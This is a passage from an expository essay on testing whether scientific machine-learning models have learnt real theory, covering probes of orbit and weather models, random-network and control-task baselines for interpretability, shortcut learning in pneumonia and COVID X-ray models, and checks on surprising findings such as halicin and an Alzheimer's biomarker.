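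Two replies appeared in February 2026. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that the extra training destroyed what the network had learnt. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the network unchanged and fitted a linear probe to its activations. The probe's estimates of force had a correlation of 0.91 with the true values in new conditions, compared with 0.05 for the retrained network. One reason may be that the retraining examples all had a sun of the same mass, so they didn't represent the range of orbits in the original data. The 0.91 slightly overstates the probe's accuracy, because the researchers chose the layer that did best on the test cases. Retraining can also make a network appear to have already learnt something it hadn't. For a simulated supernova that a network had failed to learn, the probe reached a correlation of only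 about 0.2, but retraining raised the correlation to 0.71 by teaching the network something new.

This reply weakens the conclusion that the orbit network contained no information about forces. But it doesn't show that the network uses that information when learning a new task, which is what Vafa and colleagues set out to test.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the design of the network. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated them as separate symbols, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and varied how many past positions the network received. With 100 positions, a linear probe recovered the dimensions of the elliptical orbit almost perfectly ($R^2$ about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, it recovered the force almost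 perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well. They call the first network Keplerian and the second Newtonian. The Newtonian network predicted positions less accurately over long periods.

Two positions give a planet's velocity, and to predict the next position the network has to work out how that velocity will change, which the force determines. This makes the result for two positions less surprising. More importantly, a network can predict orbits using a correct theory other than the one the assessor has in mind. The assessor can't tell from predicted positions whether the network is using Kepler's theory or Newton's, but can find out by asking it about forces.

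Results from later models are better but not conclusive. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (November 2026) retested whether models learn forces, using similar orbits. A network that used relative coordinates and an added form of temporal learning raised the average cosine between predicted and true force directions from 0.337 to 0.544. A cosine of 1 would mean identical directions, and 0.544 corresponds to an error of about 57 degrees. In *JEPA-Anything* (2026), the frequencies inside a newer model followed Kepler's law relating the size of an orbit to its period, with an exponent of −1.4991 where theory gives −1.5. The match is precise, but it concerns a regularity in the orbits, not the force. According to *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (2026), Newton's law can be recovered from a network designed to represent bodies and the forces between pairs of them.

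### Why one model passes some tests and fails others

Training favours whatever reduces the loss on the training data, and some parts of a theory reduce it much more than others. Wind and pressure are in balance over most of the globe every day, so Pangu-Weather would forecast badly if it hadn't learnt something like that balance. The rapid growth of tiny errors hardly appears in records that leave out small-scale processes, and a model can forecast better without it. So it is not surprising that Pangu-Weather passes the test for balance but fails the test for error growth.

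Vafa and colleagues, for example, took networks trained to predict moves in the board game Othello and retrained them to reconstruct the board. The networks often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the true one. The networks had retained enough information about the board to predict moves, but not enough for other questions about it. Similarly, *Do Tabular Foundation Models Know Physics?* (2026) found that general-purpose models for tables of data interpolate physical measurements well but show no sign of using the quantities' dimensions (such as length or mass), which constrain every physical law.

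*Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026), which examines how video models respond to forces, warns that a model can produce a wrong video even though it has learnt the law. An assessor should therefore vary a failed test before concluding what the model has not learnt, for instance by testing the same relation in a more familiar setting.

A set of results like these gives a better description of what a model can be used for than a single verdict on whether it "has learnt physics". Pangu-Weather looks suitable for trying out ideas about large-scale waves and storms, as Hakim and Masanam recommend, provided that someone checks promising results with a physics-based model. It is unsuitable for estimating how much forecasts would improve with better measurements. A co-folding model can suggest how a ligand sits in a natural protein similar to those in its training data, but not whether a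 mutation would stop the ligand from binding. These limits don't necessarily disappear as models grow. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) found that larger models were often better, but could be worse for particular equations or conditions.

### Whether constructed inputs are fair

One could object that it is unfair to count wrong answers on such tests against a model. AlphaFold 3, for example, was not trained on proteins with 11 amino acids swapped for unsuitable ones, and evolution would be unlikely to produce them.

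For some uses, failing such a test shouldn't matter much. A chemist who wants to place ordinary ligands in natural proteins can estimate the model's accuracy from a large benchmark of such cases, and the results on altered proteins barely change that estimate. A forecaster who needs next week's weather can accept a model without a butterfly effect. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ask whether anyone would want to restore the effect if doing so made the model less accurate, and point out that many physics-based models leave out sound waves because they hardly affect the weather.

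But the intended use often lies outside the training data too. Drug designers want to know about molecules that nobody has made, and adding a methyl group is one of the most common changes they try. Emergency planners most need forecasts of record-breaking storms. A test confined to familiar cases would hide the errors that matter to these users. Models can also succeed outside their training data. Pangu-Weather responded as theory predicts to an average atmosphere with no humidity, which is at least as unnatural as an altered protein.

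The objection is stronger when the model never receives the information it needs. If the alignment of related proteins stays the same after a mutation, some of the error may come from the database search rather than the network. A researcher who wants to improve the network should test it again with the alignment removed or corrected. A drug designer who uses the whole system will get the wrong answer whichever part caused the error.

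It is also unfair to mark a model against a theory whose answer for the constructed case is uncertain. The simulations of CDK2 gave ATP only a 61 per cent chance of staying bound to the natural protein, although crystals show the two bound together, so the simulations can't settle small differences. Hassanzadeh and colleagues make a similar point about the weather, where much of what scientists believe about how errors grow comes from numerical models with known faults.

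Assessors can avoid some of these problems by moving away from familiar cases in small steps. Hakim and Masanam did this by varying the strength of their low-pressure systems, and Masters and colleagues by adding methyl groups one at a time. If a model follows the theory for the first few steps and then departs from it, the assessor learns roughly where the model stops being usable. If it departs at the first step, as Chai-1 did with glucose, a very unusual input can't explain the failure.

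## Ruling out agreement that is due to chance or built in

Few theories give answers as definite as those physicists can calculate for a constructed storm, so an assessor more often lists the features a model relies on and counts how many the field already considers important. The count means little until the assessor knows how high it would be for a model that had learnt none of the theory. It can be high because a broad theory and a generous expert allow almost any feature to count as a match, because the theory was already in the data or the inputs, or because someone tried several models and reported the one that fitted best. The assessor therefore needs to run the same assessment on something that cannot have learnt the theory, as a control.

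### Twelve matches out of twenty

Suppose a network predicts from gene activity which patients will respond to a drug. The assessor takes the network's 20 most influential genes and finds that 12 appear in published work on how the drug acts. The assessor then draws 20 input genes at random, counts the matches in the same way, and repeats this many times. Biologists have linked about half of all the input genes to the drug in some way, so the random lists contain 10 matches on average, with a standard deviation of 2.2.

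The excess agreement is therefore 12 − 10 = 2 genes, or 0.9 standard deviations. If each gene in a random list has an independent 50 per cent chance of matching, 25 per cent of random lists have 12 or more matches, 2 per cent have 15 or more, and about 0.1 per cent have 17 or more. So 12 matches are very weak evidence that the network has learnt any pharmacology, while 17 would be strong evidence against chance.

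An assessor who doesn't know these probabilities can count instead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends the formula

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of random results at least as good as the real one}}{1+\text{number of random results}}.$$

If 252 of 1,000 random lists have at least 12 matches, *p* is 253/1,001, or 0.25. With only 20 random lists, *p* can't fall below 1/21, or 0.048, however good the real result is.

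It also helps to ask how many matches a network that *had* learnt the theory would produce. If 80 per cent of its top genes would match, a count of exactly 12 is over five times as likely from a random list as from such a network. If only 60 per cent would match, the same count is slightly more likely from the network, by a factor of 1.5.

The activity of different genes often rises and falls together, so the genes in the random lists should be as closely correlated as those in the network's list. If the 20 genes formed five groups of four, and each group matched or failed as a whole, 19 per cent of random lists would have 16 or more matches. A network that favours highly active genes may also pick well-studied ones, so the random genes should be as active as the network's.

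### How easily random results look meaningful

Geneticists use genome scans to look for stretches of DNA shaped by natural selection, and often trust the results more when the genes in those stretches have functions that make sense. In *A Critical Assessment of Storytelling*, Pavlidis, Jensen and colleagues (2012) simulated evolution without selection, so every stretch a scan picked out was a false alarm. They showed that a scan can produce a very high rate of false alarms and that a biologist can still build a sensible story from them. Their study doesn't show how often such stories arise.

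In breast cancer research, a signature is a set of genes whose activity reflects a biological mechanism. Biologists often derive one from mice or cell cultures, and if it predicts how long patients survive, they conclude that the mechanism matters in people. Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011) tested this reasoning on 295 patients in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*. Signatures of laughter after a meal and of social defeat in mice both predicted survival. At the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, so did 67 per cent of 1,890 gene sets from a curated database, compared with 77 per cent of random sets of the same sizes. Venet and colleagues also compared each of 47 published breast cancer signatures with 1,000 random ones. Only about 40 per cent of the published signatures predicted survival better than 95 per cent of the random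 ones, and 11 did worse than the random median.

The random sets' success had a biological cause. Dividing cells switch on thousands of genes, and tumours whose cells divide quickly are more dangerous. The activity of 58 per cent of the measured genes correlated with an index of cell division, so almost any large set of genes picks up this signal. *Significant random signatures reveals new biomarker for breast cancer* even searches successful random signatures for useful genes.

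*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer* argues in reply that a real signature predicts a direction, for instance that high activity goes with poor survival, which halves the number of random successes. It also argues that random signatures will fail in other groups of patients. Predicting a direction does help, but it only reduces 77 per cent to about 38 per cent, compared with the 2.5 per cent expected if genes had nothing to do with survival. The argument about other patients is weaker, because repeating a study can expose a fluke but not a confounder that is present in every group. In a second group, 52 per cent of the curated sets still predicted survival.

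Researchers need to measure how often success occurs by chance for each disease and procedure. *A multi-gene signature predicts outcome in patients with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma* describes a search through more than 5 million random signatures, of which only 1,138 predicted outcome in all three groups of patients. None of those predicted outcome in a fourth group.

Explanations of networks need the same kind of check. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, to see whether the heatmaps changed. The heatmaps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, didn't change, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that needs no training. Those from plain gradients and GradCAM did change. With Integrated Gradients, the outline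 of a bird remained visible, but the positive and negative scores no longer matched the original ones. Researchers still use the test, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). A method passes if its heatmaps change, which shows that it depends on the weights, but it may still describe them wrongly. Plain gradients pass, yet no attribution method did well on images in the experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues.

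The name "dead salmon" for such false findings comes from a 2009 experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found apparent brain activity that predicted what the photographs showed. They had tested many places in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. *Go Figure* (2025) replicates the result with another salmon and shows the scans before and after correction. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a case where this correction isn't enough. At every layer of the language model BERT, linear probes could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than guessing, but at no layer were they significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

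Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found something similar for sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on language models and on copies with random weights. Another language model described each feature from examples, then used the description to recognise new examples. In the larger models, the descriptions worked about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. They were close to useless when the researchers replaced the words going into a trained network with noise. One possible reason is that random layers preserve structure already in the text. Given these results, the success of Claude's descriptions of features in the protein model ESM-2 doesn't show that ESM-2 learnt those features in training.

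In later layers, however, the trained networks' features responded to a wider range of words, while the random networks' features mostly stayed tied to one word or a few. Heap and colleagues also point to earlier studies in which trained networks clearly did better than random ones, on chess and in single-layer language models. Lindsey and colleagues' probes for phage DNA are a biological example of the same result.

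Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model unchanged and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. The partly random autoencoders nearly matched fully trained ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for how well descriptions fitted the features and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts in the model. However, the best control was only loosely random, which makes the result less striking. Each direction could move until its cosine with its random starting point fell to 0.8, which allows a cosine of 0.6 with some learnt direction, whereas two random directions in that model typically have a cosine of about 0.02. When the researchers froze the directions completely, the editing score fell to about 0.6.

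At one setting, the best single feature for a concept identified it with an accuracy of 0.70 in both an autoencoder with frozen directions and a fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the number of features, since some of tens of thousands will match a concept by chance. Biologists who search thousands of features for matches with a protein database face the same problem, and should repeat the search with a random dictionary of the same size.

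Learnt features can outperform random ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026), the researchers committed in advance to changing their main claim if a random dictionary did about as well on half of 16 comparisons, and they did not have to change it. *Generative modeling of intrinsically disordered protein regions by reinforcing sparse autoencoder features* (2026) describes a program that designs protein segments to activate 30 chosen features, all common in proteins from one part of the cell. A separate model scored how well the designs suited that part. For the nucleolus, the score rose from 0.14 to 0.99 with the chosen features, but only to 0.17 with 30 random ones. For P-bodies, small clusters of RNA and protein, the chosen features lowered the score from 0.17 to 0.05, while random ones averaged 0.27. Without the random features, a reader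 could have credited the nucleolus result to the design method alone.

### Theory that was there before training

A network with random weights shows how much agreement comes from the inputs and the design. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tests a claim that language models contain a map of the world. A probe on a small model's word embeddings, the numbers that represent words before the first layer, could predict the coordinates of places with an *R*² of about 0.45. Passing the embeddings through random layers reduced this to 0.38, and the trained layers did slightly better than the random ones. Most of the map was therefore in the embeddings, and the later layers added little. An assessor could likewise test an untrained copy of AlphaFold that still has the triangle-based updates, to find out how much of the model's representation of distance comes from training.

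The result can depend on which features of the tested model the control keeps. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026) tests how well trained and untrained networks predict activity in the visual cortex, and finds that the winner depends on how researchers normalise the networks' internal activity. *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison* (2026) describes a model built on the real wiring of a fly's visual system. It beat randomly rewired versions, but lost most of its advantage when all the versions started from the same random values. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026) suggests a placebo test, in which researchers label one of the random versions "real" and compare it with the others. If that version clearly wins, the comparison is flawed.

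Probes need another control, because a probe can learn the answers itself instead of reading them from the model's activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, examined probes that identify parts of speech from the activations of the language model ELMo. For the control task, they gave each word a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might always be labelled a verb. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising words. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

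| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network could have achieved this largely by memorising. A biologist could adapt the control to proteins by giving each protein family a random label. If a probe finds zinc-binding proteins with 95 per cent accuracy and learns the random labels with 90 per cent accuracy, it may only be recognising families.

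Low selectivity can be due to the network as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that the network's activations may make the random labels easy to learn, for instance because they identify each word clearly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that the network genuinely encodes the property, but a probe could also be selective on a random network if the property is easy to read from the inputs. It is therefore best to use both random labels and a random network as controls. The random labels should also be chosen to test for whatever shortcut the assessor suspects. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the suspected shortcut was a step's position in a chain of reasoning, so the researchers shuffled the labels only among steps at the same position. All 50 probes did better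 on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

If people have built theory into some inputs, such as the ontology score in the cancer-mutation classifier, the assessor should retrain the model without them and repeat the assessment. This isn't always enough, because the remaining inputs may carry the same information. Venet and colleagues removed all known cell-division genes from a stem-cell signature, and the remaining genes still followed cell division much more closely than most genes do. So the assessor should also check how well the remaining inputs predict the deleted ones.

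Venet and colleagues had more success when they adjusted every gene's activity for the cell-division index. Most of the published signatures then lost nearly all their ability to predict survival, though a few kept it. To check that the adjustment hadn't simply damaged the data, they repeated it with the index shuffled among the patients, and the signatures predicted survival as well as they had before any adjustment.

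Deletion and adjustment do not help if the labels were based on the theory. If curators used the ontology to decide which variants cause cancer, any accurate model will tend to agree with the ontology. The assessor then needs labels from another source, such as laboratory measurements.

### Choosing among equally accurate models

Data often determine what a model should predict without determining which features it should use. The greenhouse model, for example, could have relied on either light or temperature. In breast cancer, the activity of so many genes rises and falls with cell division that very different sets of genes predict survival about equally well. Two teams can therefore publish accurate signatures, one made of stem-cell genes and the other of wound-healing genes, and each can propose a plausible mechanism.

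The problem also occurs inside a single network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example, in which two units, A and B, each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. The network still gives the right answers if an analyst switches off either unit alone. "The network uses only A" and "the network uses only B" therefore fit equally well, and neither is simpler. Further interventions can rule out both. If the analyst forces A to 1 when the input is 0, the output becomes 1, so B can't be the only unit that matters. Forcing B to 1 likewise shows that A isn't the only one. The paper recommends reporting every explanation that fits until someone has done such tests. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that sparse autoencoders that perform similarly don't necessarily find the same features, which adds to the uncertainty.

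Picking the candidate that agrees best with theory makes chance agreement more likely. In the drug example, a single random list has a 2 per cent chance of at least 15 matches, but the best of ten independent random lists has a 19 per cent chance. An assessor who tried ten models, thresholds or attribution methods should therefore compare the best real result with the best of ten random ones. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) uses this kind of control, comparing the strongest feature with the strongest one found in each shuffle of the labels.

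Reporting the agreement of all the accurate models is better than reporting that of only one. The assessor first decides how far below the best accuracy a model may fall, say one percentage point. The assessor then trains perhaps 20 networks from different starting values and on resampled patients, keeps those within the limit, and runs the same assessment on each. Suppose 16 networks qualify and have between 8 and 15 matches, with a median of 11. A paper that described only the network with 15 would overstate the agreement. Because the 16 networks learnt from overlapping data, they are not 16 independent pieces of evidence. To judge whether the median could be due to chance, the assessor can repeat the whole procedure with the patients' outcomes shuffled.

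The assessor should also report how often each feature appears. If a gene is among the top 20 in 15 of the 16 networks, accurate networks of this kind generally seem to rely on it. If it appears in only 5, a network can be accurate without relying heavily on it. When genes rise and fall together, different networks may rely on different ones, so the assessor should count them as a group. Even a gene that appears in all 16 might be unnecessary for a different kind of model. A hospital that uses only one of the networks still needs to know what that network relies on.

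### Controls and the errors they catch

| Control | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| Random features, scored by the same rules | Being impressed by matches that almost any list would produce |
| The same network with random weights | Crediting training with what the inputs or the design supply |
| A control task for a probe | Crediting the network with what the probe memorised |
| Retraining without theory-bearing inputs | Rediscovering theory that people put in |
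| Adjusting for a suspected confounder | Mistaking a general signal, such as cell division, for a specific mechanism |
| A placebo, with one random version labelled "real" | Trusting a comparison that favours one side |
| The best of equally many random results | Taking the luckiest of several analyses for a finding |
| A set of equally accurate models | Treating one model's features as the only ones that work |

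## Deciding what to do when model and theory disagree

In the drug example, 12 of the network's 20 most influential genes appeared in published work on the drug, and eight didn't. A mismatch like this can have several causes, so it would be premature to dismiss the eight as noise or announce them as new drug targets. The network may rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the available data but plays no part in the phenomenon. The explanation may be unfaithful, meaning that the network doesn't rely on those genes. The reference knowledge may be wrong or incomplete. Or the network may rely on a real relationship that is new to science.

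### Testing the causes in order

It makes sense to start with the test that takes the least effort. Suppose the network predicts that patients with high activity of a gene, G, will respond better to the drug, but no publication links G to the drug.

1. Check that the network responds to G. The assessor raises G's activity in the inputs, runs the network again and sees whether the predictions change. If they don't, the explanation was probably unfaithful and there is no mismatch to explain. If they do, the assessor retrains the network several times to see whether the reliance on G persists.
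2. Check the reference knowledge. If nobody has studied G, the network has run into a gap in the literature and contradicts nothing. If researchers have studied G and found no effect, the assessor checks whether they used the same drug and similar patients. Weak reference knowledge removes an objection to G but isn't evidence for it, so the assessor still needs the next test.
3. Look for a shortcut. Perhaps one hospital treated the healthier patients, and its laboratory also happened to record higher values for G. The assessor can compare patients within each hospital, and then try the network on a hospital that supplied no training data. If G no longer predicts the response, it was probably a shortcut. If it still does, the assessor has ruled out only the shortcuts that are missing from the new data.
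4. Test G without the network. For example, biologists could switch the gene off in tumour cells and see whether the drug works less well.

A better model or explanation cannot replace the last test. Oh and Jin argue that evidence about how the phenomenon works has to come from outside both, for example from an experiment or a similar system that scientists already understand.

### Pneumonia patients with asthma

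In the mid-1990s, researchers on a large American project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that neural networks were the most accurate method, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for the simpler logistic regression. Another program, less accurate but with readable rules, learnt a rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying, even though asthma makes pneumonia much more dangerous.

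The rule was true of the records. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Suppose that 5 per cent of asthma patients die after intensive care, compared with 11 per cent of all patients, but that 20 per cent would die if they stayed at home. A model that predicts 5 per cent is accurate about the records, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to admit would send these patients home. Asthma does affect the risk, so it isn't a shortcut in the strict sense. The model gets the direction of the effect wrong because it can't separate the effect of asthma from the effect of the treatment.

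Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with data on 14,199 of the patients. They used a model that adds up separate contributions to the log-odds of death:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=b+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j).$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability of death, each $f_j$ is a curve for one feature, and the $f_{ij}$ cover a few pairs of features. About 11 per cent of the patients died, so a term of −0.5 would lower an average patient's predicted risk to about 7 per cent. The model had an AUC of 0.857, slightly higher than the other methods in the comparison, but asthma lowered the predicted risk in this model too.

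The curves are the model's own calculation, so the explanation was faithful, and the medical knowledge was well established. But testing the model at another hospital might not have exposed the problem, because doctors there probably also treated asthma patients urgently. The researchers could explain the pattern only because they knew how hospitals had treated the patients. To estimate the risk without intensive care, they would have needed records of asthma patients who didn't receive it, and doctors can't ethically withhold care to create such records.

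A modeller can repair this model by deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk, but the records don't show by how much. The repaired model may also do worse on held-out patients from the same records, because they received the same care as the patients in the training data. In the slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) warns that models score better on the test set when they learn patterns like the asthma one, and advises modellers to keep suspect features in the model during training and edit their terms afterwards. If they left asthma out, the model could learn part of the pattern through related features such as wheezing, where it would be harder to spot. After the repair, the model's agreement with medicine about asthma is no longer evidence in its favour, because the modeller imposed that agreement.

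The original team knew several ways to correct how the neural networks handled asthma, but they chose logistic regression for use on patients because they couldn't tell what else the networks had got wrong. Their caution seems justified, since the 2015 model also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the original team had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care, but they recommend investigating before editing the model's terms.

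Other odd patterns in the model had different causes. It didn't distinguish between heart rates from 40 to 120 because no patient had a recorded rate in that range. Hospital staff had apparently treated all such rates as normal and entered them as 0, as they did for 91 per cent of patients. The predicted risk also jumped at age 67 and again at 86. The first jump might reflect retirement and changes in health insurance. The second might reflect how doctors treat very old patients, or it might be an artefact of the model. Caruana and colleagues suggest training on another sample to see whether the second jump persists.

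### X-ray networks that read the markers

A test at new hospitals did expose the fault in networks meant to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. The Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science school, describes how Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and their supervisor Su-In Lee examined such networks. Other researchers had mostly published instructions for building their networks, not the trained networks, so the team followed them to train its own. The networks did well on held-out images from the original dataset, but their accuracy fell by half on images from other hospital systems.

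The dataset made it easy for a network to get the right answers without recognizing COVID-19. If all the COVID-19 images come from one collection and all the others from another, a network can classify every image correctly by learning to tell the collections apart. The team calls this worst-case confounding. Statistical corrections don't help, because the first collection contains no healthy patients to compare with the sick ones.

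The fall in accuracy didn't show what the networks relied on. Heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the corners of the images and the laterality markers, the letters that label the left or right side of the body. Because heatmaps can mislead, the researchers checked them by editing the images. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* describes how they took pairs of X-rays, one with COVID-19 and one without, and swapped the written markers. A network that relied only on the lungs would have given the same answers, but the swap showed that these networks' performance depended on the markers. An assessor who repeats this test should also swap something of similar size that carries no information, in case the editing itself disturbs the network.

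The team also trained other networks to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. These changes usually flipped the original classifiers' predictions, so the changes must have included features the classifiers used. The markers were therefore probably not the only shortcut, and deleting them from every image would not have been enough to make the networks safe.

Networks trained on images collected entirely in one region lost a similar amount of accuracy on outside images, although the researchers had expected such a dataset to be less prone to confounding. Changing the network's design made little difference compared with changing the data. According to Physics World, the researchers recommend that every hospital in a study supply both positive and negative cases. Janizek also warns that a faulty network can look sound to someone who checks only a handful of X-rays.

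### New antibiotics

Chemists can often test a surprising prediction directly. Known antibiotics fall into structural classes, such as the penicillins, whose members share a chemical core. Stokes and colleagues used a neural network to find the antibiotic halicin. An assessor who expected every antibiotic to resemble a known one would have rejected it. *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance*, a review, puts halicin's structural similarity to known antibiotics at only about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1.

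Wong and colleagues went further in 2024 and asked which part of a molecule led a network to predict that it would work as an antibiotic. They measured how well 39,312 compounds stopped the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* from growing, trained networks on the results and applied them to about 12 million other compounds. For each promising compound, a search program cut off different pieces to find small fragments that the network still predicted to be active. Compounds that shared such a fragment formed a possible new class.

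The researchers then tested 283 compounds in the laboratory and found that the active ones were concentrated in the classes suggested by the fragments. One class acts against two kinds of drug-resistant bacteria, MRSA and vancomycin-resistant enterococci, and it also worked in infected mice.

The mouse results confirm that the compounds kill bacteria. Active compounds were also concentrated in the predicted classes, which is better evidence for the explanation because it suggests that the fragments matter in real bacteria as well as in the network. To test one fragment more strictly, chemists can alter it while leaving the rest of the molecule unchanged, then keep the fragment and alter the rest. Even if the fragment proves essential, they still have to find out how it harms the bacteria.

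### A relation between two descriptions of a knot

When a model's result surprises mathematicians, they can settle the matter with a proof. A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space, and its signature is a whole number that comes from an algebraic description of the knot. For many knots, the space around the loop also has a natural geometry, with quantities such as volume. *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (Davies, Veličković and colleagues, 2021) describes a network trained to predict the signature from the geometric quantities. The network succeeded, although existing theory gave no reason to expect a connection (DeepMind, 2021).

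The researchers used feature attribution to see which quantities mattered most. This led the mathematician Marc Lackenby to define a new one, the natural slope, which is roughly twice the signature. The team conjectured that the difference between them was never larger than a constant times the volume, plus another constant. The conjecture held in several large datasets, but the researchers then constructed knots that broke it. They eventually proved a different version:

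$$|2\sigma(K)-\mathrm{slope}(K)|\le c\,\mathrm{vol}(K)\,\mathrm{inj}(K)^{-3}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the signature of the knot $K$, vol is the volume, $c$ is a constant that is the same for all such knots, and inj is the injectivity radius, which is small if the space around the knot is very narrow somewhere. The extra factor allows a larger difference when this radius is small.

The false conjecture is a warning for scientists who can't prove their results. It had passed tests on data from several sources, much like a medical pattern that holds at several hospitals, and failed only when the researchers searched for unusual knots. It is reasonable to want a surprising result to show which possible relations are worth studying, even if the network arguably did little else. Once the proof existed, nobody needed to trust the network or the attributions.

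### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

A more recent finding has not yet been confirmed. Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood. The company Prima Mente built Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model, to learn from these fragments and from methylation, the chemical tags that help control genes. The company then trained a classifier on top of Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's disease, using blood from 81 people, about half of whom had the disease. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes an attempt to find out what the classifier relied on.

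Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation, so the researchers expected the Alzheimer's classifier to rely mainly on methylation. They used a sparse autoencoder to find nine internal features that accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with the length of the DNA fragments. The result seemed surprising but didn't contradict earlier findings, because nobody had systematically studied fragment length in Alzheimer's. Cancer researchers already use fragment length to detect tumours.

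The researchers then tested the idea without Pleiades. They calculated 2,478 measures of fragment length, kept the 11 that were most consistently useful in resampled training data, and fitted a logistic regression. They did the same with methylation and with estimates of which cells the DNA came from. The table gives the results for 25 people from a separate study.

| Measures used | AUC | 95 per cent confidence interval |
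|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell of origin | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Fragment length did better than guessing (an AUC of 0.5) in people whose data were not used in training. This is encouraging, particularly because the two groups differed in age and in how doctors had diagnosed the disease. But 25 people are too few to establish how well it works. It is also uncertain whether fragment length generalises better than methylation, because their intervals overlap so much.

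The simple classifier provides evidence about the disease but doesn't show how Pleiades works. To confirm that the original classifier relies on fragment length, the researchers could alter the lengths of the fragments they give it and see whether its predictions change. They also need to rule out shortcuts, such as differences in how samples were handled. If a blood sample stands too long before processing, white blood cells break down and release long pieces of DNA. A clinic that handled patients' samples differently from those of healthy volunteers could therefore create a false link between fragment length and the disease.

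Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length may reflect such a confounder. The final classifier didn't detect Parkinson's disease (AUC 0.51), which the researchers take as a sign that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's. It could also mean that the classifier doesn't work on samples from another source. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need blood samples from Alzheimer's patients, Parkinson's patients and healthy people, all collected and processed in the same way.

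Goodfire says validation in larger groups is under way. The trade publication GEN reports Pleiades is also part of a clinical study at 15 British sites, intended to help classify patients with suspected neurodegenerative disease. Good results there would support using Pleiades, but they wouldn't by themselves show that the disease changes fragment length. For now, the link is a hypothesis with some independent support.

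### The cost of being wrong in either direction

An assessor who rejects every surprising result can only confirm what the field already knows. They would have caught the asthma problem, but would also have rejected halicin and the relation between signature and slope. This bias can be hard to see. For example, a team that trains ten equally accurate models and keeps the one that agrees best with theory may discard the only one that learned something new.

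Accepting every surprise is no better. Suppose scientists find 1,000 unexpected patterns, of which 50 are real and 950 come from shortcuts or other faults. If they accept them all, 95 per cent of their discoveries will be false. If they first test each pattern on data from a new source, and 80 per cent of the real patterns pass but only 10 per cent of the false ones, they are left with 40 real patterns and 95 false ones, so about 30 per cent of those that pass are real. A second, equally good test would raise this to 77 per cent, provided that it catches different faults. If it misses the same faults, all 95 false patterns could pass again, and the share of real ones would fall to 25 per cent. For example, testing on data from a third or fourth hospital adds little if all the hospitals send asthma patients to intensive care.

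How much evidence is enough depends on the intended use. Let $p$ be the probability that a pattern is real, $B$ the benefit of acting on a real one and $C$ the cost of acting on a false one. Acting is worthwhile on average if $pB>(1-p)C$, or

$$p>\frac{C}{B+C}.$$

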